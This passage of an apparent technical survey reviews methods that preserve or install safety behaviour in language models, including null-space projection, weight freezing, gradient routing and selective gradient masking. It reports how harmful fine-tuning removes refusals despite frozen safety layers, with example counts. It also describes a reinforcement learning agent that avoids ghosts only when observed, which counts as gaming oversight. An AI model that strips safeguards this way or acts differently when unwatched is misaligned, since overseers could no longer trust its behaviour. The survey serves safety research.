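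Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then kept editing. At 5,000 edits, the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell to 49 percent. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming had also declined sharply. They suggest that the edits may use up the available directions. A safety edit is normally one training run, so the 5,000 figure does not apply to it. They also point out that the guarantee covers a single sample taken before the first edit, and this limitation does apply to safety edits.

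AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma failure to a normalization step after the feed-forward block, which they think invalidates the mathematics of the projection. That seems too strong, because if the block's output on a recorded input is unchanged, the normalized output is unchanged too. The step is more likely to disrupt the calculation of the edit itself, which relies on a change in the weights adding directly to the model's internal state.

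### How NSPO trains refusal

Fang and colleagues named safety as a possible use of their projection. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, which combines the projection with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

Before training, they draw 1,000 samples from a mixture of common-sense, mathematics and code data, run them through the original model, and record the inputs to its weight matrices. For each matrix, they compute KKᵀ and its eigenvectors, discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.0005, and build P from the rest.

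Training then uses about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with rewards from Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier. GRPO computes the gradient G for each weight matrix, and NSPO replaces G with its projection, GP. As with OGPSA, an optimizer that rescales the gradient after this step can undo part of the projection.

NSPO computes P only once. OGPSA lost most of its benefit when Sun and colleagues computed its reference gradients only once. NSPO's P should still stay valid as long as the updates leave the outputs on the sample unchanged, because every layer then receives the same inputs and K does not change.

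Niu and colleagues also remove GRPO's KL penalty. They argue that the penalty works against safety training by pulling the model back towards the original, less safe one, and that projection already limits the side effects.

### Results on two models

The first three tests in the table give the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, so lower is better. The others measure knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), instruction following (AlpacaEval) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

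| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | With NSPO | Llama 3 8B | With NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 13.83 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.18 |
| SORRY-Bench | 41.88 | 19.54 | 34.15 | 16.81 |
| ALERT | 8.62 | 0.81 | 3.81 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 71.71 | 71.74 | 63.79 | 63.64 |
| GSM8K | 81.65 | 81.96 | 75.44 | 76.42 |
| MATH | 74.80 | 75.05 | 27.55 | 27.10 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.35 | 94.33 | 96.15 | 93.23 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.07 | 24.05 | 13.37 | 13.43 |

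Qwen's scores on these tests barely drop. The mathematics samples used to construct P come from GSM8K, which favors the method on that test, but MATH and MMLU are not in the reference data and their scores barely drop either.

The one clear loss is in Llama's AlpacaEval score, which fell from 96.15 to 93.23 percent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, so scores start close to 100 percent. Llama's shortfall from a perfect score grew from 3.9 to 6.8 points. More cautious answers to harmless requests could explain this. The paper's appendix includes a judging prompt for OR-Bench, a test of needless refusal, but the results include no OR-Bench scores.

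Other methods did worse on either safety or general ability. On Qwen, W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers, matched NSPO on HarmBench (0.51 percent) but cut the MATH score to 37.15. BFPO, which trains on both safety and general data, kept MATH at 74.55 but left HarmBench at 11.33. On Llama, BFPO raised AlpacaEval to 97.20, four points above NSPO, with HarmBench at 4.16. Projection may not account for the whole difference, because these methods train on fixed datasets of answers, while NSPO uses the model's own answers and a strong classifier.

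### Projection against the KL penalty

A fairer test keeps the data and rewards the same and changes only the safeguard. Niu and colleagues trained both models with GRPO alone, with GRPO plus the KL penalty, and with NSPO. GRPO alone made the models safe but considerably reduced their general ability. Adding the KL penalty restored much of that ability but lost much of the safety, while NSPO preserved most of both. This comparison is the best evidence that the projection itself helps.

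How badly the KL penalty performs depends on its coefficient β, which the paper gives as 0.1 in the text but 0.001 in the table of hyperparameters. A value of 0.1 is larger than *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04 and would keep the model close to its unsafe starting point, which might explain the weak safety results. A value of 0.001 would make the comparison more impressive. Either way, the paper tests only one penalty strength, and an intermediate value might have done better.

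Projection also adds less training time than a KL penalty. A training step on Qwen took 94 seconds with GRPO alone, 102 with NSPO and 129 with the KL penalty, which requires the original model's probabilities for every answer. On Llama, the times were 81, 85 and 108 seconds. NSPO's peak memory use was about three gigabytes higher than that of GRPO alone.

### How much the settings matter

In experiments on Qwen, Niu and colleagues varied the eigenvalue threshold and the size of the sample used to compute P. They report that larger samples preserve general ability better at some cost to safety, and that a moderate threshold gives the best balance. In theory, both settings should affect how many directions training can use. KKᵀ is a sum over tokens, so adding tokens can only raise its eigenvalues, which leaves fewer directions below a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold also leaves fewer.

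The scores hardly bear this out. The table averages their results over six safety tests and seven capability tests.

| Setting | Harmful answers (%) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 9.3 | 58.9 |
| 512 samples | 4.1 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 samples | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| 1,536 samples | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| 2,048 samples | 4.5 | 59.2 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4.2 | 59.1 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 4.4 | 59.1 |
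| Threshold 0.0005 | 4.7 | 59.3 |

A hundredfold change in the threshold moves the capability average by 0.2 points. Safety is slightly worse at the lower thresholds, as the theory predicts, but as the number of samples increases, it gets worse and then better. Most of these differences are probably noise.

The type of reference data made little difference either. The model scored 83.17 on GSM8K with code samples alone and 82.94 with mathematics samples alone. The only visible drawback of using code alone was an AlpacaEval score about two points lower than with the mixture. Perhaps ordinary text of any kind uses much the same directions inside the model, or the thresholds tested may all select nearly the same set of directions. The paper doesn't report how many directions remain, which would help decide between these explanations.

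### What the guarantee covers

The equation ΔPK = 0 holds exactly only if P comes from a true null space, and a large sample usually leaves none. If 1,000 samples average 200 tokens each, K has 200,000 columns, each a list of several thousand numbers. Unless all of these columns lie in a smaller subspace, they use every direction at least slightly, and only a zero update satisfies ΔK = 0. The threshold treats small eigenvalues as zero, which leaves some directions in which training can change the weights.

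For example, if the two recorded inputs were (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), KKᵀ would be [2, 0; 0, 0.0002]. Neither eigenvalue is zero, but the second is below 0.0005, so NSPO would use the same P as before. The projected update would then change the output for (1, 0.01) slightly, by (−0.002, 0.005).

The sum of the squared changes in a matrix's outputs, over all the recorded tokens, cannot exceed the threshold times the sum of the squared entries of the projected update. (If the code averages KKᵀ over tokens, the limit applies to the average per token instead of the sum.) This limit gives good protection while the update is small, but unlike the exact condition, it weakens as the update grows. Errors in one layer also change the inputs to the next.

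This limit does not apply to other inputs. If ordinary text in a language missing from the sample produces the input (1, 1), the projected update moves its output by (−0.2, 0.5). Per unit of the second entry, this is the same change as for any harmful request. Benchmarks similar to the sample will not detect such damage.

Niu and colleagues also prove that the projected gradient is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it does not increase the safety loss. They show that the inner product of G and GP equals the sum of the squared entries of GÛ, which is never negative. This sum can be zero, and the theorem does not guarantee that the step reduces the loss.

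How much training can achieve under this constraint depends on the harmful prompts. Each term of the gradient is δxᵀ, the product of an error signal δ and an input x. Projection changes this to δ(Px)ᵀ, so the model can learn only from the part of x that lies in directions ordinary text hardly uses. The fall in harmful answers suggests that, in these two models, harmful prompts produce enough activity in those directions for training to work.

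### Larger weight changes with smaller side effects

In plots of Qwen's parameters before and after training, NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO did, with or without the KL penalty. On ordinary prompts, however, NSPO shifted the model's internal states less than GRPO alone did and about as much as GRPO with the penalty. On safety prompts, it shifted them more than either version of GRPO.

These findings are compatible because the effect of a weight change depends on the input it multiplies. Suppose that ordinary inputs look like (1, 0), harmful ones look like (1, 0.1), and training needs to raise one output by 0.5 on harmful inputs. Raising the weight on the first entry by 0.5 does this, but it changes the output on ordinary inputs by the same amount. Raising the weight on the second entry by 5 has the same effect on harmful inputs and none on ordinary ones. A penalty on the distance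 the weights move, like the one Latif and colleagues used, would favour the first change because it is a tenth the size of the second.

Niu and colleagues prove that projection never lengthens a gradient. The greater distance could come from many steps in similar directions, from the missing KL penalty (in the comparison with standard GRPO), or from an optimizer like Adam that enlarges steps where gradients are small. The plots are also weak evidence for the distances because they use t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and does not preserve distances reliably.

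Some methods apply the idea while the model is running, without changing its weights. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng et al., 2026) learns a function that adds a refusal signal to the internal state for malicious prompts and almost nothing for benign ones. *DNAlign* (2026) projects the added signal away from a protected subspace. This keeps one part of the internal state fixed but, unlike the null-space condition on inputs, does not remove the signal on ordinary text. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) uses a null space for the opposite purpose, to preserve refusals during later fine-tuning.

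### Several preferences in turn

Developers may train a model to be harmless, then helpful, then truthful, and each new stage can weaken what the previous one taught. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent this by keeping later updates away from the directions that earlier updates used.

OrthAlign takes the singular value decomposition of the low-rank update from the first stage, which is usually safety. The left singular vectors with the largest singular values are the output directions in which that update has most of its effect. OrthAlign builds P from some of the remaining left singular vectors and multiplies the next stage's gradient by P on the left.

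NSPO multiplies by P on the right, whereas OrthAlign multiplies on the left. In the two-by-two example, projection on the left turns Δ into [0, 0; 0.3, 0.5], zeroing a row instead of a column. The first output no longer changes for any input, but the output for the recorded input (1, 0) still moves by (0, 0.3). OrthAlign therefore stops later training from overwriting the outputs that the safety update relied on most, but it does not hold the model's behaviour constant on any set of prompts. Its theory does not make up for this. One theorem puts an upper limit on the change in a safety score for which higher is better, so it limits how much the score can rise but not how much it can fall.

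A direction that barely matters after the first stage can become important once later training uses it. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues raise the smallest singular values of the safety update to the average of the largest ones and measure how much the reward on safety prompts changes. They let the next stage use as many directions as possible while keeping that change within a set tolerance.

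After all three stages on a Llama 3 model, with helpfulness and truthfulness data from the HelpSteer2 dataset, 91.3 percent of answers to harmful prompts were harmless with OrthAlign, compared with 51.9 percent with ordinary DPO. OrthAlign also scored higher on truthfulness, at 67.7 against 66.5. Its helpfulness win rate was lower, at 68.8 percent against 72.9, so some conflict between the goals remained. On a Mistral model, 88.1 percent of answers were harmless with OrthAlign and 39.2 percent with DPO, but OrthAlign's helpfulness win rate was again lower, at 67.1 percent against 73.2.

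The number of directions left open mattered much more here than the threshold did in NSPO. In a two-stage test with five runs per setting, the harmless share fell from 93.8 percent with 12 open directions to 81.3 percent with 26. The helpfulness win rate stayed between 63.6 and 65.8 percent from 14 directions up, so the extra directions made the model less safe without making it noticeably more helpful.

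## Freezing weights and masking gradients

Freezing works on individual weights, so it is simpler than gradient projection and null-space methods, which have to compute which directions to protect. Implementations usually multiply the gradient by a mask of zeros and ones before each step. Adam's rescaling can undo a projection but not this mask, since rescaling a zero gradient still gives zero. The only other requirement is that weight decay skip the frozen weights, because it shrinks weights whatever their gradient.

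### Two uses of freezing

Developers can train only the weights that seem responsible for safe behavior and freeze the rest, so that the safety edit changes little of the model. This damages other abilities if they depend on the same weights. Developers can also do the reverse, freezing the safety weights while training the model for something else, such as a customer's task, so that it keeps refusing harmful requests. This fails if the later training can make the model unsafe by changing other weights.

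The first of these problems looks likely. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons responsible for safe answers are few and much the same across trials, but overlap heavily with the neurons responsible for helpful ones. An edit confined to safety neurons would then change weights that helpfulness also depends on. The paper's models learned safety through (IA)³, which trains only scaling factors, so the overlap may be different when training changes all the weights.

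The relevant neurons can also change during training. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to stop producing harmful concepts by changing only the neurons tied to each concept. The activations and gradients of those neurons shifted so much at each step that a selection made at the start soon became outdated. Their method, TRuST, therefore reselects the neurons during training, and it needed up to 22 times fewer steps than leading alternatives. TRuST also uses a new selection score and new training objectives, so the repeated selection probably explains only part of the speed-up.

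### Choosing layers and neurons

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, freezes whole layers by setting their gradients to zero during later fine-tuning. It freezes a block of neighbouring middle layers that they had found to carry a model's ability to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. In Llama 3 8B, the block is layers 6 to 12 of 32.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used activation patching to find the important layers. They ran a model that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning alongside the original on the same text, and replaced its internal state after one layer with the original's state at every token. If refusals return, the later layers can still refuse when they receive the original's state. Refusals returned abruptly at a certain depth, around layer 15 to 17 of 32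 in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests freezing all the layers up to that point.

Other methods score smaller units. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) runs safety examples through each layer and finds the low-rank matrix that best reproduces the layer's outputs. By default, it treats the largest 20 percent of the matrix's entries as the safety-critical region. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the method compares each layer's region with the same region in a reference model and copies in the reference weights, mainly where the similarity is low. When 5 percent of the examples in a sentiment-classification task were harmful, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 56.6 percent of test requests. Replacing the selected weights cut this to 20.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the task. The reference model was a safer version of the original, made by exaggerating the effect of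 its safety training, so the improvement may come as much from the replacement weights as from the selection.

Gradients give another importance score. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) add up the size of each weight's gradient over a set of refusals, since a large gradient means that changing the weight would strongly affect the refusals. They then fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on another task with different shares of its safety-relevant weights frozen. The unsafe-answer score, averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10 percent frozen, 21.4 with 30 percent and 18.4 with 50 percent. These results include no comparison with freezing random weights, so part of the benefit could come from changing less of the model.

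Kim and colleagues argue that individual weights are the wrong units to freeze. For example, if harmful requests always give a layer with weights w₁ and w₂ the input (1, 1), its output is w₁ + w₂. Both weights matter equally, and if only w₁ is frozen, training can still change the output through w₂. The same two weights can be described by a = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and b = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The output depends only on a, so freezing a keeps the output fixed while training can still change b. If the weights start at (2, 1), raising b by √2 moves them to (3, 0), and the output is still 3.

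WSR-Tune finds such coordinates with nearly the same calculation as the null-space methods, but with inputs from refusals instead of ordinary text. Freezing 10 percent of the new coordinates lowered the unsafe-answer score to 14.7, which is below the score from freezing half of the original weights. The method does keep some numbers fixed, but each one is a combination of many stored weights, so it is close to projection.

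### Locking the safety layers

Yi and colleagues cite a 2024 warning from Wei and colleagues that freezing safety-critical neurons is not enough to stop harmful fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested whether this also holds for freezing layers. Li and colleagues had evaluated SPPFT, which freezes a block of layers, on ordinary instructions and on data containing a hidden trigger. Lee and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, freezing only the published block. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, as a range over three runs.

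| Model | Frozen layers | Original model | Nothing frozen | SPPFT layers frozen | Same number of other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6–12 of 32 | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6–14 of 32 | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 of 18 | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3 mini | 11–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

Freezing the safety layers protected refusals no better than freezing other layers. Freezing more of the model did not help either. Lee and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, freezing every layer up to the depth where patching had restored refusals (the first 18 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B). Refusal rates still fell from above 90 percent to almost zero.

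When Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the newly damaged Llama model, refusals returned only at layer 27 or 28, instead of at layer 15. Training had removed them by changing the layers that weren't frozen. As more of Llama's layers were frozen, up to 28 of the 32, the total size of the update fell to 55 percent of what it had been without freezing, but the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 57 percent above its level without freezing. Patching had correctly shown where the first fine-tuning run did its damage, but fine-tuning could also do damage in other layers.

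With freezing, a separate safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe on all six models. On OLMo 2 13B, for example, the unsafe share was 23 to 63 percent with freezing and 89 to 95 percent without it. Many of the additional safe answers did not refuse outright, and about two thirds of these non-refusals contained a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also works when the harmful data is scarce. Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its refusals after ten harmful examples, but lost them by 25. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen model still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests and learned its new task. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. Freezing layers can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it can't stop someone who chooses how many to include.

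### Why a frozen neuron can give a different output

Even if the right weights are frozen, their output can change when training elsewhere in the network changes their input. For example, a neuron with a weight of 2 returns 2 when its input is 1, but returns 3 if training moves that input to 1.5. The null-space condition prevents this for the sampled text, but freezing some of the weights does not.

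One remedy is to cut the connections that carry changes into the frozen part of the network. *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (Mobahi and Bartlett, 2026) does this with a method called Dispersed Elastic Fine-Tuning (DEFT). DEFT estimates how much removing each neuron would harm the network, freezes the neurons whose removal would do the most harm, and leaves the rest trainable. Before training, it permanently sets to zero every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one. Connections in the other direction remain, so new learning can use the old features.

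Suppose a frozen neuron adds twice the output of another frozen neuron to the output of a trainable one. If those outputs are 1 and 0.2, it returns 2.2. Cutting the connection from the trainable neuron immediately lowers this to 2.0, but later training can't change it again. If the connection stayed and training raised the trainable neuron's output to 1.5, the frozen neuron would return 3.5. DEFT cuts such connections, which introduces a small error immediately but prevents a growing one later. It also merges neurons that have nearly the same function, which frees some of them for the new task.

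Mobahi and Bartlett tested DEFT on image classifiers that had learned 20 kinds of object and were then trained to recognize house numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.1 percent accuracy on the numbers but left only 7.5 percent on the objects. DEFT reached 89.8 percent on the numbers and kept 52.1 percent on the objects. Training only the final layer kept 63.1 percent on the objects but reached only 36.1 percent on the numbers.

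Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, separated the effect of cutting connections from the effect of choosing the right neurons. Aguilar froze 70 percent of the neurons in VGG-8, a small image classifier, and then trained it on house numbers. The table gives accuracy on the old task. Accuracy on the new task was 80 to 82 percent in every case.

| How the frozen neurons were chosen | Incoming connections cut | Connections kept |
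|---|---|---|
| Aguilar's removal-value | 57.3 | 5.6 |
| DEFT's score | 52.1 | 5.1 |
| At random | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Neither choosing the neurons carefully nor cutting the connections works alone. Freezing the carefully chosen neurons without the cuts preserved no more accuracy than freezing random ones, and the cuts preserved almost none when the frozen neurons were random. The frozen part also has to be large. With 40 percent of the neurons frozen and the connections cut, removal-value preserved 18.5 percent accuracy, while training the whole network at a lower learning rate preserved 32.6 percent.

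### Guarded Freezing

Cutting incoming connections is not practical in a language model because each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running list of numbers. Changes from any trainable layer can reach all later layers through this stream. Aguilar's policy, Guarded Freezing, therefore uses removal-value where the incoming connections can be cut and another score, drift-value, where they cannot.

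Removal-value is computed from a neuron's capacity c, which is the length of its outgoing weight vector times the typical size of its activation. In a layer of N neurons with total capacity E, the score is Nc/(E − c). If four neurons have capacities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, their scores are about 2.7, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.4. Within a layer, the score ranks neurons in the same order as capacity, so the formula can affect the ranking only when the method compares neurons in different layers.

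Drift-value estimates how much a change in one weight would disturb the rest of the network. If a weight connects input xⱼ to output yᵢ, changing it by δ changes yᵢ by δxⱼ, whatever the weight's current value. The expected squared disturbance is then proportional to

rᵢ² × (average of xⱼ²),

where rᵢ measures how strongly later computation amplifies yᵢ. One pass over a few ordinary prompts supplies both quantities, and the method freezes the weights with the highest scores. For two inputs with average squares of 4 and 0.25, and two outputs with rᵢ² equal to 1 and 9, the four scores are 4, 0.25, 36 and 2.25. Freezing half of the weights would lock both of those on the busier input.

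Drift-value resembles a coarse version of the null-space method. It uses the average square of each input, which is a diagonal entry of KKᵀ divided by the number of tokens, while the null-space method uses the whole matrix. If ordinary text always produced inputs of the form (1, 1), the two average squares would be equal, and only the whole matrix would show that the direction (1, −1) is unused. In Aguilar's tests, a score based on the inputs alone preserved nearly as much as the full drift-value, so most of the benefit appears to come from protecting weights whose inputs have large average squares.

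Guarded Freezing locks all the attention weights and, in the language experiments, 35.2 percent of each feed-forward matrix. In these experiments, six models trained on 150 invented facts for 40 passes through the data, with no safety training. The measure of retained ability was the lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. With drift-value selection, the models learned 98 to 99 percent of the facts.

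| Model | Before training | Attention frozen | Attention and random weights frozen | Attention and drift-value weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.449 | 0.297 | 0.328 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.642 | 0.338 | 0.446 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.577 | 0.356 | 0.426 | 0.502 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.664 | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.659 | 0.307 | 0.407 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.716 | 0.402 | 0.534 | 0.633 |

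Freezing attention alone did badly on most of these models and left Qwen3-4B performing close to chance. In Qwen3-1.7B, attention caused only about half of the changed inputs to a frozen set of neurons. Trainable feed-forward neurons caused another 27 percent, and the remaining quarter came from frozen neurons whose own outputs had changed.

The gain from choosing weights by drift-value instead of at random was usually about a third of the loss that remained after freezing attention. Where that loss was small, as in SmolLM2-1.7B, the choice made little difference. Drift-value did no better in these tests than the Fisher score, an older measure based on squared gradients. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, drift-value moved ahead after 160 passes, but recalculating the Fisher score every 20 passes eliminated the difference. This fits the finding of Mansi and colleagues that a fixed selection goes out of date,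 though drift-value's selection changed more slowly than the Fisher score's.

The learning rate may matter as much as the mask. When only attention was frozen in Qwen3-1.7B, halving the learning rate raised retained accuracy from about 0.36 to 0.49, almost as high as the drift-value mask achieved at the original rate. Training all the weights at the lower rate still taught the model 99 percent of the facts. Aguilar chose the higher rate to stress retention, so the table probably overstates how much freezing would help a developer who has tuned the learning rate.

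Freezing every original weight and training only new ones, as low-rank adapters do, does not guarantee that a model keeps its existing abilities either. Aguilar taught an image model to recognize three-dimensional shapes while keeping its backbone frozen. Adding neurons lowered its image accuracy only from 0.728 to 0.725. Adding small adapter modules with the same number of new weights lowered it to 0.373, because the modules stayed active on ordinary images and changed the inputs to the frozen layers.

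### Masks that depend on the training example

All these masks treat every training example alike. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) uses different masks for different examples, so the developer can choose which data changes which part of the network. As the gradient travels backwards through the network during backpropagation, gradient routing multiplies it at chosen connections by a number that depends on the example. Multiplying by 1 lets the gradient through, and multiplying by 0 blocks it. The model still computes its outputs as usual.

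The simplest demonstration used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0 to 4 train only one half of the code, and 5 to 9 only the other. A separate decoder given only the half trained on 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

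Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers of a language model with 303 million parameters. Related words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that entry, although their gradients had not been routed there. They call this absorption. Once part of the network has learned something useful, it also helps to predict related, unlabelled text. This reduces the prediction errors on that text, which puts less pressure on other weights to learn the same thing.

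Absorption matters most when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests and trees. They added extra neurons, routed the relevant words to these neurons during training, and deleted the neurons afterwards. When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories, because filtering left the unlabelled ones in the data. When all the forest stories had labels, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to relearning. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data it affected.

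In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, 20 words related to virology were routed to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology texts relevant to weapons (by 1.69). Brief training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two of the biology texts, the loss on biology texts was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The biology figure was almost as high (0.17) without the 20 routed words, so the effect was not limited to those words.

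### Overseeing a learner with few labels

Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to behaviour, which is closer to a safety edit than removing knowledge is. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to move around a five-by-five grid, where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In some episodes the trainer could not tell which square the agent had reached, but the agent could see in advance which squares the trainer could check.

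Ordinary reward training gave −1 for reaching a ghost that the trainer could identify and +1 for reaching any other final square. The learner found a shortcut, avoiding ghosts when it was observed and seeking nearby ones when nobody could check.

The routed version had two expert modules and a gate that set how much each was used. When the trainer could see that the learner had reached a diamond, only the diamond expert was updated, and the gate was trained to use it. When the trainer could see that the learner had reached a ghost, the ghost expert was trained in the same way. Episodes without labels trained the whole network. After training, Cloud and colleagues switched off the ghost expert. With 5 percent oversight, the remaining policy did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much, and it had some success even at 1 percent.

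Here the labels determined where in the network learning took place, rather than which behaviour earned a reward. But the method needs two behaviours that can run separately and a network that stays competent after one is removed. Cloud and colleagues say these conditions will not always hold, and that results are sensitive to which data they route and which part of the network they route it to.

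### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It sets aside a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer as forget weights, which will hold the knowledge to be removed. All the other weights are retain weights. A classifier sorts the training text into material to forget, material to keep and unlabelled material, and each gets different treatment:

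- For text to forget, the model computes its predictions with all the weights, but the method sets the gradients of the retain weights to zero, so only the forget weights change.
- For text to keep, the method sets the forget weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the retain weights learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains all the weights normally.

When training ends, the developer sets the forget weights to zero permanently.

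Suppose a model multiplies its input by r + f, where the retain weight r starts at 1 and the forget weight f starts at 0. A biology example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 3. Ordinary training with a squared-error loss raises both weights equally, to r = 2 and f = 1. Setting f to zero then leaves an output of 2, so half of what the model learned survives. With the mask, only f changes. It approaches 2, and setting it to zero returns the output to 1. This model also shows absorption, because once f has reached 2, an unlabelled copy of the biology example produces no error and so does not change r.

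The older version of gradient routing masks the gradients of activations. This also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers, and it still lets forget data change some of the retain weights. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the retain weights. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, SGTM removed more of the target knowledge and did less damage to other knowledge.

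They measured how much knowledge escapes the mask by training a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is 965,000 divided by 144 million, was about 0.7 percent. It stayed below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, whereas for data filtering it is 100 percent by definition.

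Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging for larger models. But with 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final English loss was only as low as a filtered model's after 80 percent of its training.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, a topic that made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, the forget weights were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and many articles on other topics contain some biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles from the training data, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

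SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, meaning that it removed more biology knowledge. It kept more ability in the related sciences than the strict filter did, but less than the weak one. On general topics, its loss was slightly higher than that of a model trained on everything, equivalent to wasting about 5 or 6 percent of the computing power. Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general topics because they spent more of their training on those topics.

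To test how durable the removal was, Shilov and colleagues trained all of each model's weights on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training, needed only 50 steps. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 350. SGTM therefore makes relearning about as slow as if the model had never read the biology articles, which is probably the most a removal method can achieve. Some of this resistance may come from the SGTM model's weaker general ability. A weakly filtered model that was stopped early, at the same general loss, relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages.

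### Masking from the start of training

A mask applied during pretraining can control where a model stores knowledge. In a finished model, the knowledge is already spread across weights that have other uses, so freezing can only restrict later changes, but tests by Lee and colleagues show that later training can often reach the same result through the weights that were not frozen. SGTM also gives a developer two models from one training run, one with the forget weights for trusted users such as medical researchers, and one without them for everyone else.

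SGTM requires developers to choose what to isolate before training begins, label at least part of the data and train the model from scratch. A company that discovers a new danger in an existing model would have to start again to use the method. SGTM also does not teach the model to refuse requests. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model without the dangerous knowledge could still use such information if a user put it in the prompt, so it would need other safeguards.

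Their evidence comes from models far smaller than those in most work on safety edits. It consists of losses on biology and Spanish text, because models this small are too weak for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities.

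## Low-rank adapters: rank, modules and layers

Developers often choose low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because it needs less memory than full training. Two studies from 2025 found that it also removes most of the alignment tax, but a third, from 2026, found that it usually makes the tax worse. The three studies trained LoRA at very different learning rates, which may explain much of the disagreement.

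### What the formula restricts

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, so for an input x the adapter adds αb(aᵀx) to the output. The vector a sets how strongly the adapter responds to each input, and b sets the direction in which the output moves. A rank of r allows r such pairs.

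The formula limits the rank of the update but not which inputs it affects. Suppose ordinary text produces the input (1, 0), a harmful request produces (1, 2), α is 1 and b is (0.4, 0.3). If a is (0, 1), the adapter moves the output for the harmful request by (0.8, 0.6) and does not change the output for ordinary text. If a is (2, 0), it moves both outputs by (0.8, 0.6). Both updates have rank one and the same effect on the harmful request, so training on harmful requests alone would not favor the first. A null-space method would rule out the second because it changes the output for ordinary text.

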